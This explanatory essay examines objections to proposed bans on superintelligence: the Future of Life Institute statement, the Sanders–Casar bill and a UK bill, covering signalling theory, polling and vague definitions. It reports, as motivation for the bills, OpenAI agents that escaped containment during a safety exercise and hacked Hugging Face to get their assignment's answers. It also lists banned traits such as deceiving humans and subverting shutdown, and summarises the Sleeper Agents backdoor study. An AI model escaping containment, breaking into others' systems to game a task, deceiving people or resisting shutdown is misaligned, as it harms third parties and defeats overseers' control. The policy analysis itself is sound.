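# Objections to Conditional Bans on Superintelligence Development

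## What the proposed bans say and who opposes them

A conditional ban on superintelligence prohibits its development until stated conditions are met. Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and several leading AI companies have said they aim to build it. Supporters of a ban fear that nobody could control such a system, and that losing control could lead to humanity's disempowerment or even extinction. Not all opponents deny the danger. Some think a ban would fail, others think it would let a rival develop the technology first or would stifle useful research, and some think superintelligence is too far off to legislate about.

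The dispute is about three texts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned on extreme risks from technology since 2014, published a public call in October 2025. In September 2026 a British member of Parliament introduced a bill, and two weeks later two members of the US Congress introduced another. Neither bill has become law. Although all three texts are described as bans, they differ enough that a strong objection to one may not apply to another at all.

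### The public call

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* ("the Statement") consists of a short paragraph of context and one sentence in which the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports developing it.

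The context paragraph defines superintelligence as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". An AI that proves theorems better than any living mathematician but cannot run a company or win a negotiation would not meet this definition. The institute's own press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a slightly lower threshold, with "most" cognitive tasks instead of "essentially all". The difference hardly matters in a petition, but it could determine who goes to prison under a criminal statute.

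The ban is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, so they are necessary for lifting it, but meeting them does not guarantee that it ends. The first condition concerns what scientists believe about safety, not safety itself. The sentence does not specify who judges whether either condition is met, what share of scientists would count as a broad consensus, or which country's public has to buy in.

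The institute launched the Statement on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Hardin lists among the signatories the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The signatories also include Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; evangelical leaders; five Nobel laureates; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

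The organisers describe a modest aim, which is to create common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge here means that everyone knows this and knows that the others know it. Russell played down the prohibition further, calling the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He reads it as a demand for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might kill everyone. Regulators treat new drugs in much the same way, withholding approval until they have the evidence. But the Statement does not provide the staff, procedure or standard of proof that a drug regulator has.

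### The bill in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act ("the Act") on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The Act followed a summer of alarming incidents. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders cited one in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment.

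Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a bill that would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. The bill's definition is looser than the Statement's, since it can include a system that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also ban systems that show any one of several "precursor" traits, meaning capabilities that could lead to superintelligence.

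Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would pause other advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. It would start at once and end when a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has filled its posts and issued clear rules. Developers and sellers of advanced AI would then have to obtain a charter from the department. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI.

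Individuals who violate the Act would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a common name for forced dissolution. The Act would also commit the United States to seeking agreements against superintelligence worldwide, supported by coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department.

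Only one of these parts, the pause, has a condition for lifting it, as the Statement's prohibition does. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the Act would "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" advanced AI. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but the sponsors' accounts of the Act give no safety finding that would end it. The pause could be lifted once a department has people and rules in place, without scientific consensus or public consent. An administration that moved quickly might meet that condition within a year or two. A hostile one could prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving the posts empty, or it could fill them and write weak rules.

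This mix of permanent and temporary provisions has split people who might otherwise agree. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for large language models, wants a federal AI agency and accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for some years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral, binding one country while others stay free to continue.

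The Act has poor prospects in its present form. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, even though several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In November, as Del Schlangen recounts in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" for the new Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. In early December, however, Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders had again urged both the pause and the ban in a Senate speech.

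### The bill in Westminster

The British bill has had less attention, though its published text is more fully worked out. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026, and the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, in its May 2026 wording, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, subvert or get round the authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition doesn't mention human-level performance. A system that was highly capable in every other way could fall outside it if it lacked the power to overcome the authorities, while a narrower system skilled at sabotage might meet it.

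Developing such a system on purpose would be a crime, and so would recklessly disregarding the risk of developing one. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally have to order the destruction of the model and the equipment behind it. ControlAI's proposal would apply the same penalties to anyone who intentionally pursues automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI with little human direction, even if superintelligence does not yet exist. The ban would also bind the Crown, so government laboratories would not be exempt.

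Much of the draft deals with enforcement. The Home Secretary would register the main suppliers of computing power for AI, and those suppliers would have to record who uses it and for what. Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems there. Work done wholly outside the United Kingdom would not be an offence. To cover the rest of the world, the draft imposes a duty to seek a treaty, which should include "verification, inspection and enforcement arrangements". The draft sets no condition for lifting the ban.

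The bill will almost certainly not pass. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons points out in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that such bills rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support the bill. They did not rule out narrower measures on national security.

Of the three texts, only the Statement would ban superintelligence until stated conditions hold, and it has no legal force. Both bills would have legal force, but their bans have no built-in end.

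### Four kinds of ban

How much an objection weighs depends on what sort of ban it meets, and here four sorts need separating.

A declaration such as the Statement has no legal force. It cannot give China the lead, because it does not require American laboratories to slow down, and no engineer can be jailed over any loose wording in it. Its critics have to argue instead that it is empty, or that it commits its signatories to a policy they have not thought through.

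The position is nearly the reverse for a national law, such as the Act or Sobel's bill. The definition matters a great deal because prosecutors and courts will apply it. Checking compliance is more manageable because a government can inspect premises within its borders. The serious difficulty is that other countries can continue developing superintelligence.

A treaty without checks closes that gap only on paper, because states promise each other to stop but can't reliably tell whether the others have. The standard precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. If one party to such a treaty on AI cheated, it would continue development while the others stopped, and they might not find out until too late.

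Finally, a treaty may include verification, which lets each party check whether the others are keeping the ban. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, international inspectors visit declared sites. Researchers have drafted a similar agreement for superintelligence. If the checks work, this kind of treaty best addresses the worry about rivals. Unlike weaker kinds, however, it draws the objection that whoever runs the inspections would have a great deal of power over computing everywhere.

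### The objectors

Frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train the most capable models, argue that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so a careful builder should get there first. Accelerationists hold that rapid progress in AI is the surest way to cure disease and end poverty, so delay means more people die. National-security critics warn that a country that stops development will lose to one that continues. Free-market critics distrust the means of enforcing a ban, especially broad criminal offences and a new federal department. People sceptical of superintelligence think it is distant or ill-defined, so a ban on it would in practice restrict only ordinary AI.

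These camps are not unanimous. A researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a Google DeepMind engineer both endorsed the Act. President Trump put the security argument bluntly when he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", although he says the word now stands for AI in general, because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, shares the concern for security but reaches the opposite conclusion. Browne (2026) argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty. Mullen and Rice, who both had careers in American security policy, signed the Statement.

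Among free-market critics, Schlangen objects that the Act would punish reckless as well as intentional violations, and would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has long opposed basing AI regulation on the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe.

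Two of the Statement's earliest critics do not fit neatly into any of the types. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on the Trump administration's AI plan, called the Statement counterproductive and silly. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and dismissed the text as a "Stop AI" letter, while also doubting that even human-level AI would arrive soon. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi, a blogger who had signed the Statement, set out their case as a dilemma. Without global coordination, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, but coordination would create an organisation with nearly unchecked power, which Ball and Krishnan think is worse. The blogger replied that other options exist, and that even if they did not, it is strange to prefer letting somebody build superintelligence.

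Ball rejects the Statement because its ban is not permanent. A plain statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence would have drawn no protest, Ball said, but it was hard to see how existing research could continue under a demand for safety first. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the Statement and thought that clause was a concession to people like Ball. Marcus, by contrast, rejects the Act because its ban is permanent.

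The objections are easiest to follow in roughly the order that a ban's parts would come into play if a legislature adopted one. First, people call for the ban in public. Drafters define what it covers, and legislators decide whether it is the right time to act. A trigger then brings a system or project under the ban. This is a property or event, which might be superintelligence itself or some earlier sign. Once the ban applies, somebody has to check compliance, or the parties have to accept that nobody will. Rival states and developers respond. Finally, somebody has to decide whether the conditions for lifting the ban have been met.

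## Whether signing a call for a ban costs anything or changes anything

The usual objection to a public call for a ban is that signing it requires no sacrifice. Most people who signed the Statement, including the Duke of Sussex, don't build frontier AI, so a ban would take nothing away from them. No signatory owes anyone anything if a ban never comes or if it fails. Economists call such a message cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. On this view, even a very long list of signatures is weak evidence of how many people would stand by a ban once it began to hurt.

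According to thezvi, Dean Ball said that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". It would have to specify which experiments become crimes, who inspects the data centres and what happens to a country that refuses to join. The signatories endorsed the goal without having to address these details.

### When a signature is informative

The complaint assumes that a free message carries no information. Economists have studied that assumption closely, and it is only partly right.

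Michael Spence argued in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a signal can be informative when it is harder for some people to send than for others. Employers can't see which applicants are able, but a degree can show them, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get one.

The same reasoning applies to a petition. Suppose half the people invited to sign are committed, meaning they would back a ban even if it slowed medical research or started a quarrel with China. The other half are casual and would stop backing it in those cases. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart. Signing brings each person 10 units of benefit in approval and publicity. If signing has no drawbacks, everyone signs, and an outsider who sees a name on the list still sees a 50% chance that the signer is committed.

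Signing could also require a pledge, such as a promise never to own shares in an AI company. Suppose signing is worth 10 units to everyone, and the pledge takes away 5 from a committed person and 20 from a casual one. Committed people sign and end up 5 ahead. Casual people would end up 10 behind, so they don't sign, and every name on the list belongs to a committed person. The pledge separates the two groups only if it takes away less than the benefit of signing from committed people and more than that benefit from casual people. If it took away 5 and 8, both groups would still sign, and the pledge would leave everyone worse off without showing who is committed.

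Real petitions probably fall in between. An AI researcher who hopes to work at a frontier developer takes a small risk by signing, and a retired admiral may fear looking foolish. If 90% of committed people and 60% of casual ones signed, a signature would be weak evidence of commitment, raising the chance that the signer is committed from 50% to 60%.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that a message can also be informative when the speaker gives up nothing to send it. In their model, a speaker has information that a listener needs for a decision. Suppose an expert knows how dangerous a technology is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The government wants to set restrictions at exactly the level of the danger, and the expert wants them 0.1 tighter. The expert can't credibly report an exact figure, because if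 the government believed it, the expert would have a reason to exaggerate.

The expert can still give a credible report that is less precise, saying only "low" for a danger below 0.3 or "high" for anything above. The government then sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An expert who sees a danger of 0.2 would like restrictions of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the expert says "low". The expert gains nothing by lying, so the government can believe the report. If the expert wants restrictions at least 0.25 tighter than the government does, the expert's word alone is not credible. Even when their interests are closer, communication can fail, because an expert whom the government ignores has no reason to choose words carefully.

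Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio know things about AI that most legislators don't. Like anyone else, they would die in a catastrophe and would be worse off if a ban delayed a cure they needed. Their interests overlap with the public's enough for their signatures to count as evidence of danger, even if signing requires no sacrifice. An actor's signature adds very little evidence, and the signature of someone who would want AI stopped however safe it was adds none. So the complaint is too dismissive of signatures as evidence of what experts believe, but it is largely right that they don't show what signatories would sacrifice.

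### Common knowledge

The Statement's organisers answer differently, saying they meant the signatures to create common knowledge, not to prove that signers had sacrificed anything. The political scientist Michael Chwe explained why common knowledge matters in *Rational Ritual* (2001), a book about public ceremonies and the problem of acting together.

Suppose two senators each privately favour a ban, but neither will say so without the other. An aide separately tells each senator that the other agrees, but neither knows whether the other has been told the same. The first may therefore stay silent, expecting the second to do so. If the aide instead tells them together, the information becomes public between them and the doubt disappears, without anyone having to give anything up.

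Publishing the list makes it common knowledge that these people say they oppose a rush to superintelligence, and most of them had little reason to lie about that. This is a good answer to the charge that a signature is pointless if it requires no sacrifice. But it doesn't make the signatures good evidence of commitment. Only something true can be common knowledge, and whether the signatories would accept the sacrifices of stopping is visibly as uncertain as before.

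How much signing a call for a ban matters depends on what keeps developers from stopping. If each would gladly stop provided its rivals did, they mainly lack assurance about one another, and common knowledge of their wishes could supply much of it. But if a developer would prefer to continue while its rivals stopped, it would race whatever it knew about their wishes, and only enforcement would change its behaviour. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI developers. Its evidence is that a developer that slowed down alone would lose out, which fits either case. The harder question is whether a developer would slow down if all the others already had.

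### An aim without a plan

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI, defended the Statement against Ball on similar grounds. He argued that people first establish that they care about something and work out specific plans afterwards. He also doubted that a ban would have to take the form Ball feared, and asked why, even if it did, it would be worse than doing nothing. Ball conceded that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense.

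Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, compared the call for a ban to calls to ban child labour, which people rightly made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. That is surely true, but it concerns how hard the later work will be and doesn't show that it's wrong to state the aim first.

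Ball has a better point about what people agreed to. Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* records a debate in which Tegmark said the law need not define superintelligence. Companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a powerful system was safe, much as drug makers do. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime, not a ban, and Tegmark accepted that other industries' rules had inspired it. Sanders and Casar, by contrast, propose a permanent prohibition with prison terms. Someone could sign the Statement in good faith with either policy in mind and be appalled by the other.

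Tegmark also argued in the debate that anyone who rejects the Statement must think companies should be free to build superintelligence without scientific consensus or public support. But someone can reject the Statement and still favor other safeguards, as Ball does. He wants liability law to deal with most harms and technical standards to develop from experience, and he supports screening synthetic DNA orders so that nobody can use AI to make a pathogen. Even if these measures are inadequate, as Tegmark thinks, they are different from simply leaving companies free to build it.

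### The letters of 2023

In an earlier public letter, published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 33,700 people signed, according to the Sentience Institute, but no leading laboratory paused.

Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July, when the proposed pause would still have had two months to run. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Steve Wozniak signed the same letter, and all three signed the Statement two and a half years later. Readers couldn't tell from the signatures which signatories would keep asking for restraint and which would soon compete at the frontier, as the petition example would lead us to expect when signers give up nothing by signing.

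The letter may have harmed its own cause, even if signing it did the signatories no harm. The blogger behind thezvi declined to sign it but was glad at first that it existed, and now considers that reaction a mistake. For years, opponents have used the letter to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if they all wanted an immediate pause.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. One of its stated aims, too, was to create common knowledge. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it.

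Executives don't normally say that their product might kill everyone, so their signatures look more informative than a celebrity's. A cynic could answer that the warning also advertised the product's power. The sentence included no call to stop, and all three companies kept building. But it left a lasting public record, so critics no longer have to establish that the industry takes the danger seriously. Russell, for example, could defend the Statement in 2025 by pointing to the developers' own fears.

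### What the poll measured

The institute released a poll with the Statement to show that the signatories were not alone. Its headline figures were 64% agreement and 5% support for the status quo. The polling firm, Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and through a panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" that closely resembles the Statement's definition of superintelligence. They also read that proponents expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

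The 64% combines two answers. Thirty percent said that superhuman AI should never be developed. About 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe, which is close to the Statement's first condition. Neither answer includes a legal prohibition or its enforcement through prison or inspectors.

The 5% figure is more misleading. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), these respondents wanted development "as quickly as possible". Roughly another 11% preferred to leave it to normal business processes, which also fairly describes the status quo in 2025. Bryson Gillette combined both groups into the 16% it called "bought in", and classed another 16% as ambiguous. Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence comes from subtracting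 the 5% from 100, so it counts undecided people and supporters of business as usual. The fairer comparison is 64% to 16%, which is still four to one.

Ignorance of AI doesn't seem to explain the result. Among respondents who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored badly. But 59% of the whole sample thought competition with other countries was a good reason to develop it, so an opponent of a ban might well persuade some of the 64% by bringing up China.

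Wording also affects poll results. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities found slightly lower support for a pause than other pollsters had, and suggested that its more neutral framing might explain the difference. In the same survey, 70% wanted AI regulated in the way food and drugs are, while 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Poll answers also commit respondents to nothing. Respondents have no particular reason to lie, but they also have no reason to think hard about the downsides of the policies they support.

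### What followed

The Statement had 32,214 signatures when thezvi wrote about it, and more than twice that by July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition released that month, was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that such coordination might be needed.

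These signatories have plenty to lose from a slowdown, so the complaint about celebrities doesn't apply to them. They also know far more than the public about how close their companies are to automating AI research, so their warning is worth having. But their request was modest. Notebookcheck notes that the petition does not ask anyone to stop, and that OpenAI and Anthropic later backed it as companies. An Anthropic researcher takes little risk by signing alongside the chief executive.

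Endorsing the Act was different, because the Act would permanently forbid what several of these companies are trying to build. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names two current employees who endorsed it in September. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

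Both endorsed a specific bill and risked their standing with colleagues and employers. A casual supporter would probably not have done so, which in Spence's terms makes these endorsements better signals than signatures on the Statement. But they come from only a handful of self-selected people, so they are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think. Their risk was also limited, since the bill had almost no chance of passing and nobody endorsing it expected to lose a job because of it soon.

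Jacob Coxon gave up more. Common Dreams reports that Coxon resigned from Anthropic because developing the technology safely no longer seemed possible. Leaving a job at a frontier developer is strong evidence of sincere fear, but someone could share that fear and still think a ban is the wrong remedy.

The order of events is consistent with the Statement leading to the petition and the petition to the Act, but the Act's sponsors gave other reasons for it. When they announced the Act, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited that summer's incidents and the use of AI to create new viruses. It also accused the companies of doing nothing meaningful to back up earlier promises to pause or halt development if safeguards fell behind. The announcement doesn't mention the Statement, and the Act doesn't look like an attempt to carry it out, since the Act's ban has neither of the Statement's conditions.

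The Statement is slightly more likely to have influenced the British bill, because ControlAI had a draft by May 2026, before the summer's incidents. But ControlAI was already campaigning against superintelligence before the Statement appeared.

The Statement may have made opposition to superintelligence respectable on both left and right. In September 2026 Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon, who had signed the Statement. Common knowledge of such opposition could have helped bring them together, but so could that summer's incidents of AI systems breaking into other companies' computers. A signature may attract little notice by itself. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, had signed the Statement's call for a conditional ban ten months earlier.

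## How a vague definition could reach ordinary AI work

People can sign a public call without agreeing on exactly what superintelligence is, but a criminal law has to define it so that judges and juries can decide who broke the law. In his debate with Max Tegmark, hosted by Shapira, Dean Ball argued that a ban needs a definition in statute, and that any definition that covers superintelligence will also cover systems that people want.

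Ball asked the audience to imagine an AI that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and made a century of progress in some sciences within a decade. It reasons about law and writes code better than anybody and meaningfully speeds up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could exist without posing the dangers that worry Tegmark. He suspected that legislators would in practice draw the line between product versions, allowing GPT-6 but forbidding GPT-7 because it seemed too scary.

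### Ball's example a year later

Parts of Ball's imagined system have arrived about four years early. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each said one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly a computer can solve certain logic puzzles. Many mathematical problems remain open, and it is too soon for anyone to have fit a century of science into a decade.

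AI is already speeding up AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports Anthropic's estimate that in August 2026 its AI systems did 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI's systems routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days.

This helps Ball's argument, because a broad ban would now take away useful systems that exist, not just one he imagined. But he also assumed that such a system would be reasonably safe, which is harder to assume now that OpenAI agents have escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face.

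Ball also goes too far in suggesting that every definition would overreach. The Statement's definition, for example, would not cover the system he describes unless it also outperformed everyone at nearly everything else. A definition that strict might not apply until the dangerous system already exists, so drafters look for earlier triggers, which cause most of the overreach.

### What the Act would forbid

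The Act's definition of superintelligence narrowed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. In their summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The bill they introduced on 23 September, S. 5493, covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as Stan reports. A model that was only as good as people at programming, translation and tax law could have met the first definition but would not meet the second.

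The newer wording is still open to dispute, starting with which humans to compare the system with. Suppose a court tests a model on 100 cognitive tasks, and it beats the average adult at 80 of them, a typical professional at 45 and the best specialist at 15. The model would count as superintelligent if "human performance" means the average adult's, but would be legal if it means a professional's. The choice of tasks could matter just as much, since a list with more programming and less childcare would raise the model's score.

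A system can also qualify if it can plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The blogger Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, thinks this would arguably include a narrow model that can design a pathogen. That reading seems too broad, because designing a pathogen is only one step in such a plan, and the system would also have to be able to carry out the rest.

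The Act would probably ban that model anyway, because it also forbids systems with precursor traits. Del Schlangen explains in Reason that the bill defines a precursor trait as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that it lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and using it only inside a company would still count as deploying it. Schlangen's article and Roll Call between them identify five of the traits:

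- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means making them easier to design
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth is probably subverting shutdown commands, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders mentioned when it announced the Act.

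The words "could lead to" would matter most if a court treated the six traits as examples rather than a complete list, because almost any general improvement in AI, such as longer memory or cheaper training, could lead to superintelligence. If the list is complete, only the traits themselves are uncertain, but they are still broad. Ganglani points out that software that automatically tunes a model's training settings is already a weak form of self-improvement, and engineers use such software all the time.

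A ban that covers possession and funding would also apply to people who don't build AI. A university that keeps a copy of a downloadable model possesses it, and a pension fund that buys newly issued shares in an AI company arguably funds its models.

Some safety research would be at risk too. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. They then tested whether standard safety training would remove the deceptive behaviour, and it often didn't. Those models were designed to deceive people, so they would seem to have a banned trait, and a researcher would need an exemption to repeat the experiment.

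The criminal penalties also apply to recklessness, which in American law usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An engineer who had no idea that a model might deceive people would be innocent, but one who kept training it after reading a test report that warned of deception might be guilty. This gives companies a reason not to write such reports.

The penalties, up to 20 years in prison or forced dissolution, are severe by the standards of technology law. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, they would apply even to attempts to break or evade the rules. Ganglani contrasts them with the European Union's AI Act, under which the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

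The pause on advanced AI is much clearer than the ban on precursor traits because it depends on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers can estimate this before training by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25. Doubling the parameters would bring the total to about 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold. Training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, but a company can tell in advance whether a project would exceed the limit.

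### Whether the Act would ban today's models

Schlangen's main criticism is that the Act would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already built. He cites a press release in which the Act's sponsors said today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The Act lists both abilities as precursor traits, so current models appear to be illegal under the Act if the sponsors' description is right.

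A court would look at what a particular model can do, and would not treat a press release as law. After the summer's incidents, the hacking trait is easy to establish for at least some models. The research trait is harder to establish, because "automate" could mean doing part of the research or all of it. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 describes AI agents that write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and judge the results. A defence lawyer could argue that these agents do not yet automate "the process" of research.

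The lawyer would have more trouble with "greatly accelerate". In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. If progress went from 100 units a year to 200, AI would account for more than 50 of the extra 100, which it seems fair to call a great acceleration.

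But METR's estimate was uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. At the low end, progress rose from 100 units to 130, and AI might have added only a little over 15 units, which few people would call great.

Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated" progress more exactly. Capabilities must advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold very soon. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded that the company had already crossed it. Congress could therefore make the Act's phrase more precise by replacing it with a number, although measuring that number would require access to a company's internal records.

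Schlangen is probably right that the Act's words cover some current frontier models. This may not be a drafting mistake, because the sponsors believe that companies are losing control of these models and may well want to stop them. According to their summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company might be able to fix a model before anyone went to prison. That may work for weapons knowledge, but removing the ability to do AI research looks much harder, because a model that is very good at ordinary programming will also be useful for programming AI.

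If the Act does reach today's frontier models, it would also prevent some of their benefits. Daniel Castro of ITIF called the ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. He said AI's benefits were already tangible while many of the worst risks remained speculative, and that safety research should proceed alongside development. He also predicted that China would gain the lead.

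Castro's statement treats the Act as a ban on "advances in artificial intelligence" generally, but the bill is narrower than that. Casar told reporters that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. A hospital could keep using a small model that reads X-rays, as long as the model had no precursor trait. But many of the benefits Castro has in mind would come from general-purpose frontier models, which are the most likely to have a precursor trait. Castro also assumes that the dangers are speculative, which is still true of extinction but no longer true of AI systems breaking into other people's computers.

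### How doubt stops lawful projects

A vague law can stop work that it doesn't actually forbid. This is a chilling effect, in which people abandon lawful work because they fear that a court may judge it unlawful. A simple model shows how it happens. A developer goes ahead with a project only if

V > p × F

where V is the value of the project to the developer, p is the chance that a court will judge it to be in scope, and F is the loss if that happens.

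A hypothetical software company worth $500 million is considering a coding assistant that would earn it $10 million. The assistant is lawful, but the company's lawyers can't rule out that a court would find it accelerates AI research. If the court then dissolved the company, its owners would lose $500 million. The project is worth the risk only if the chance of dissolution is below 2%, which is 10 divided by 500. At 3%, the expected loss is $15 million, more than the assistant would earn, so the company drops the project.

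If the heaviest penalty were a $40 million fine, the company would go ahead at any risk below 25%. An equally vague definition would do far more damage if the penalty were dissolution.

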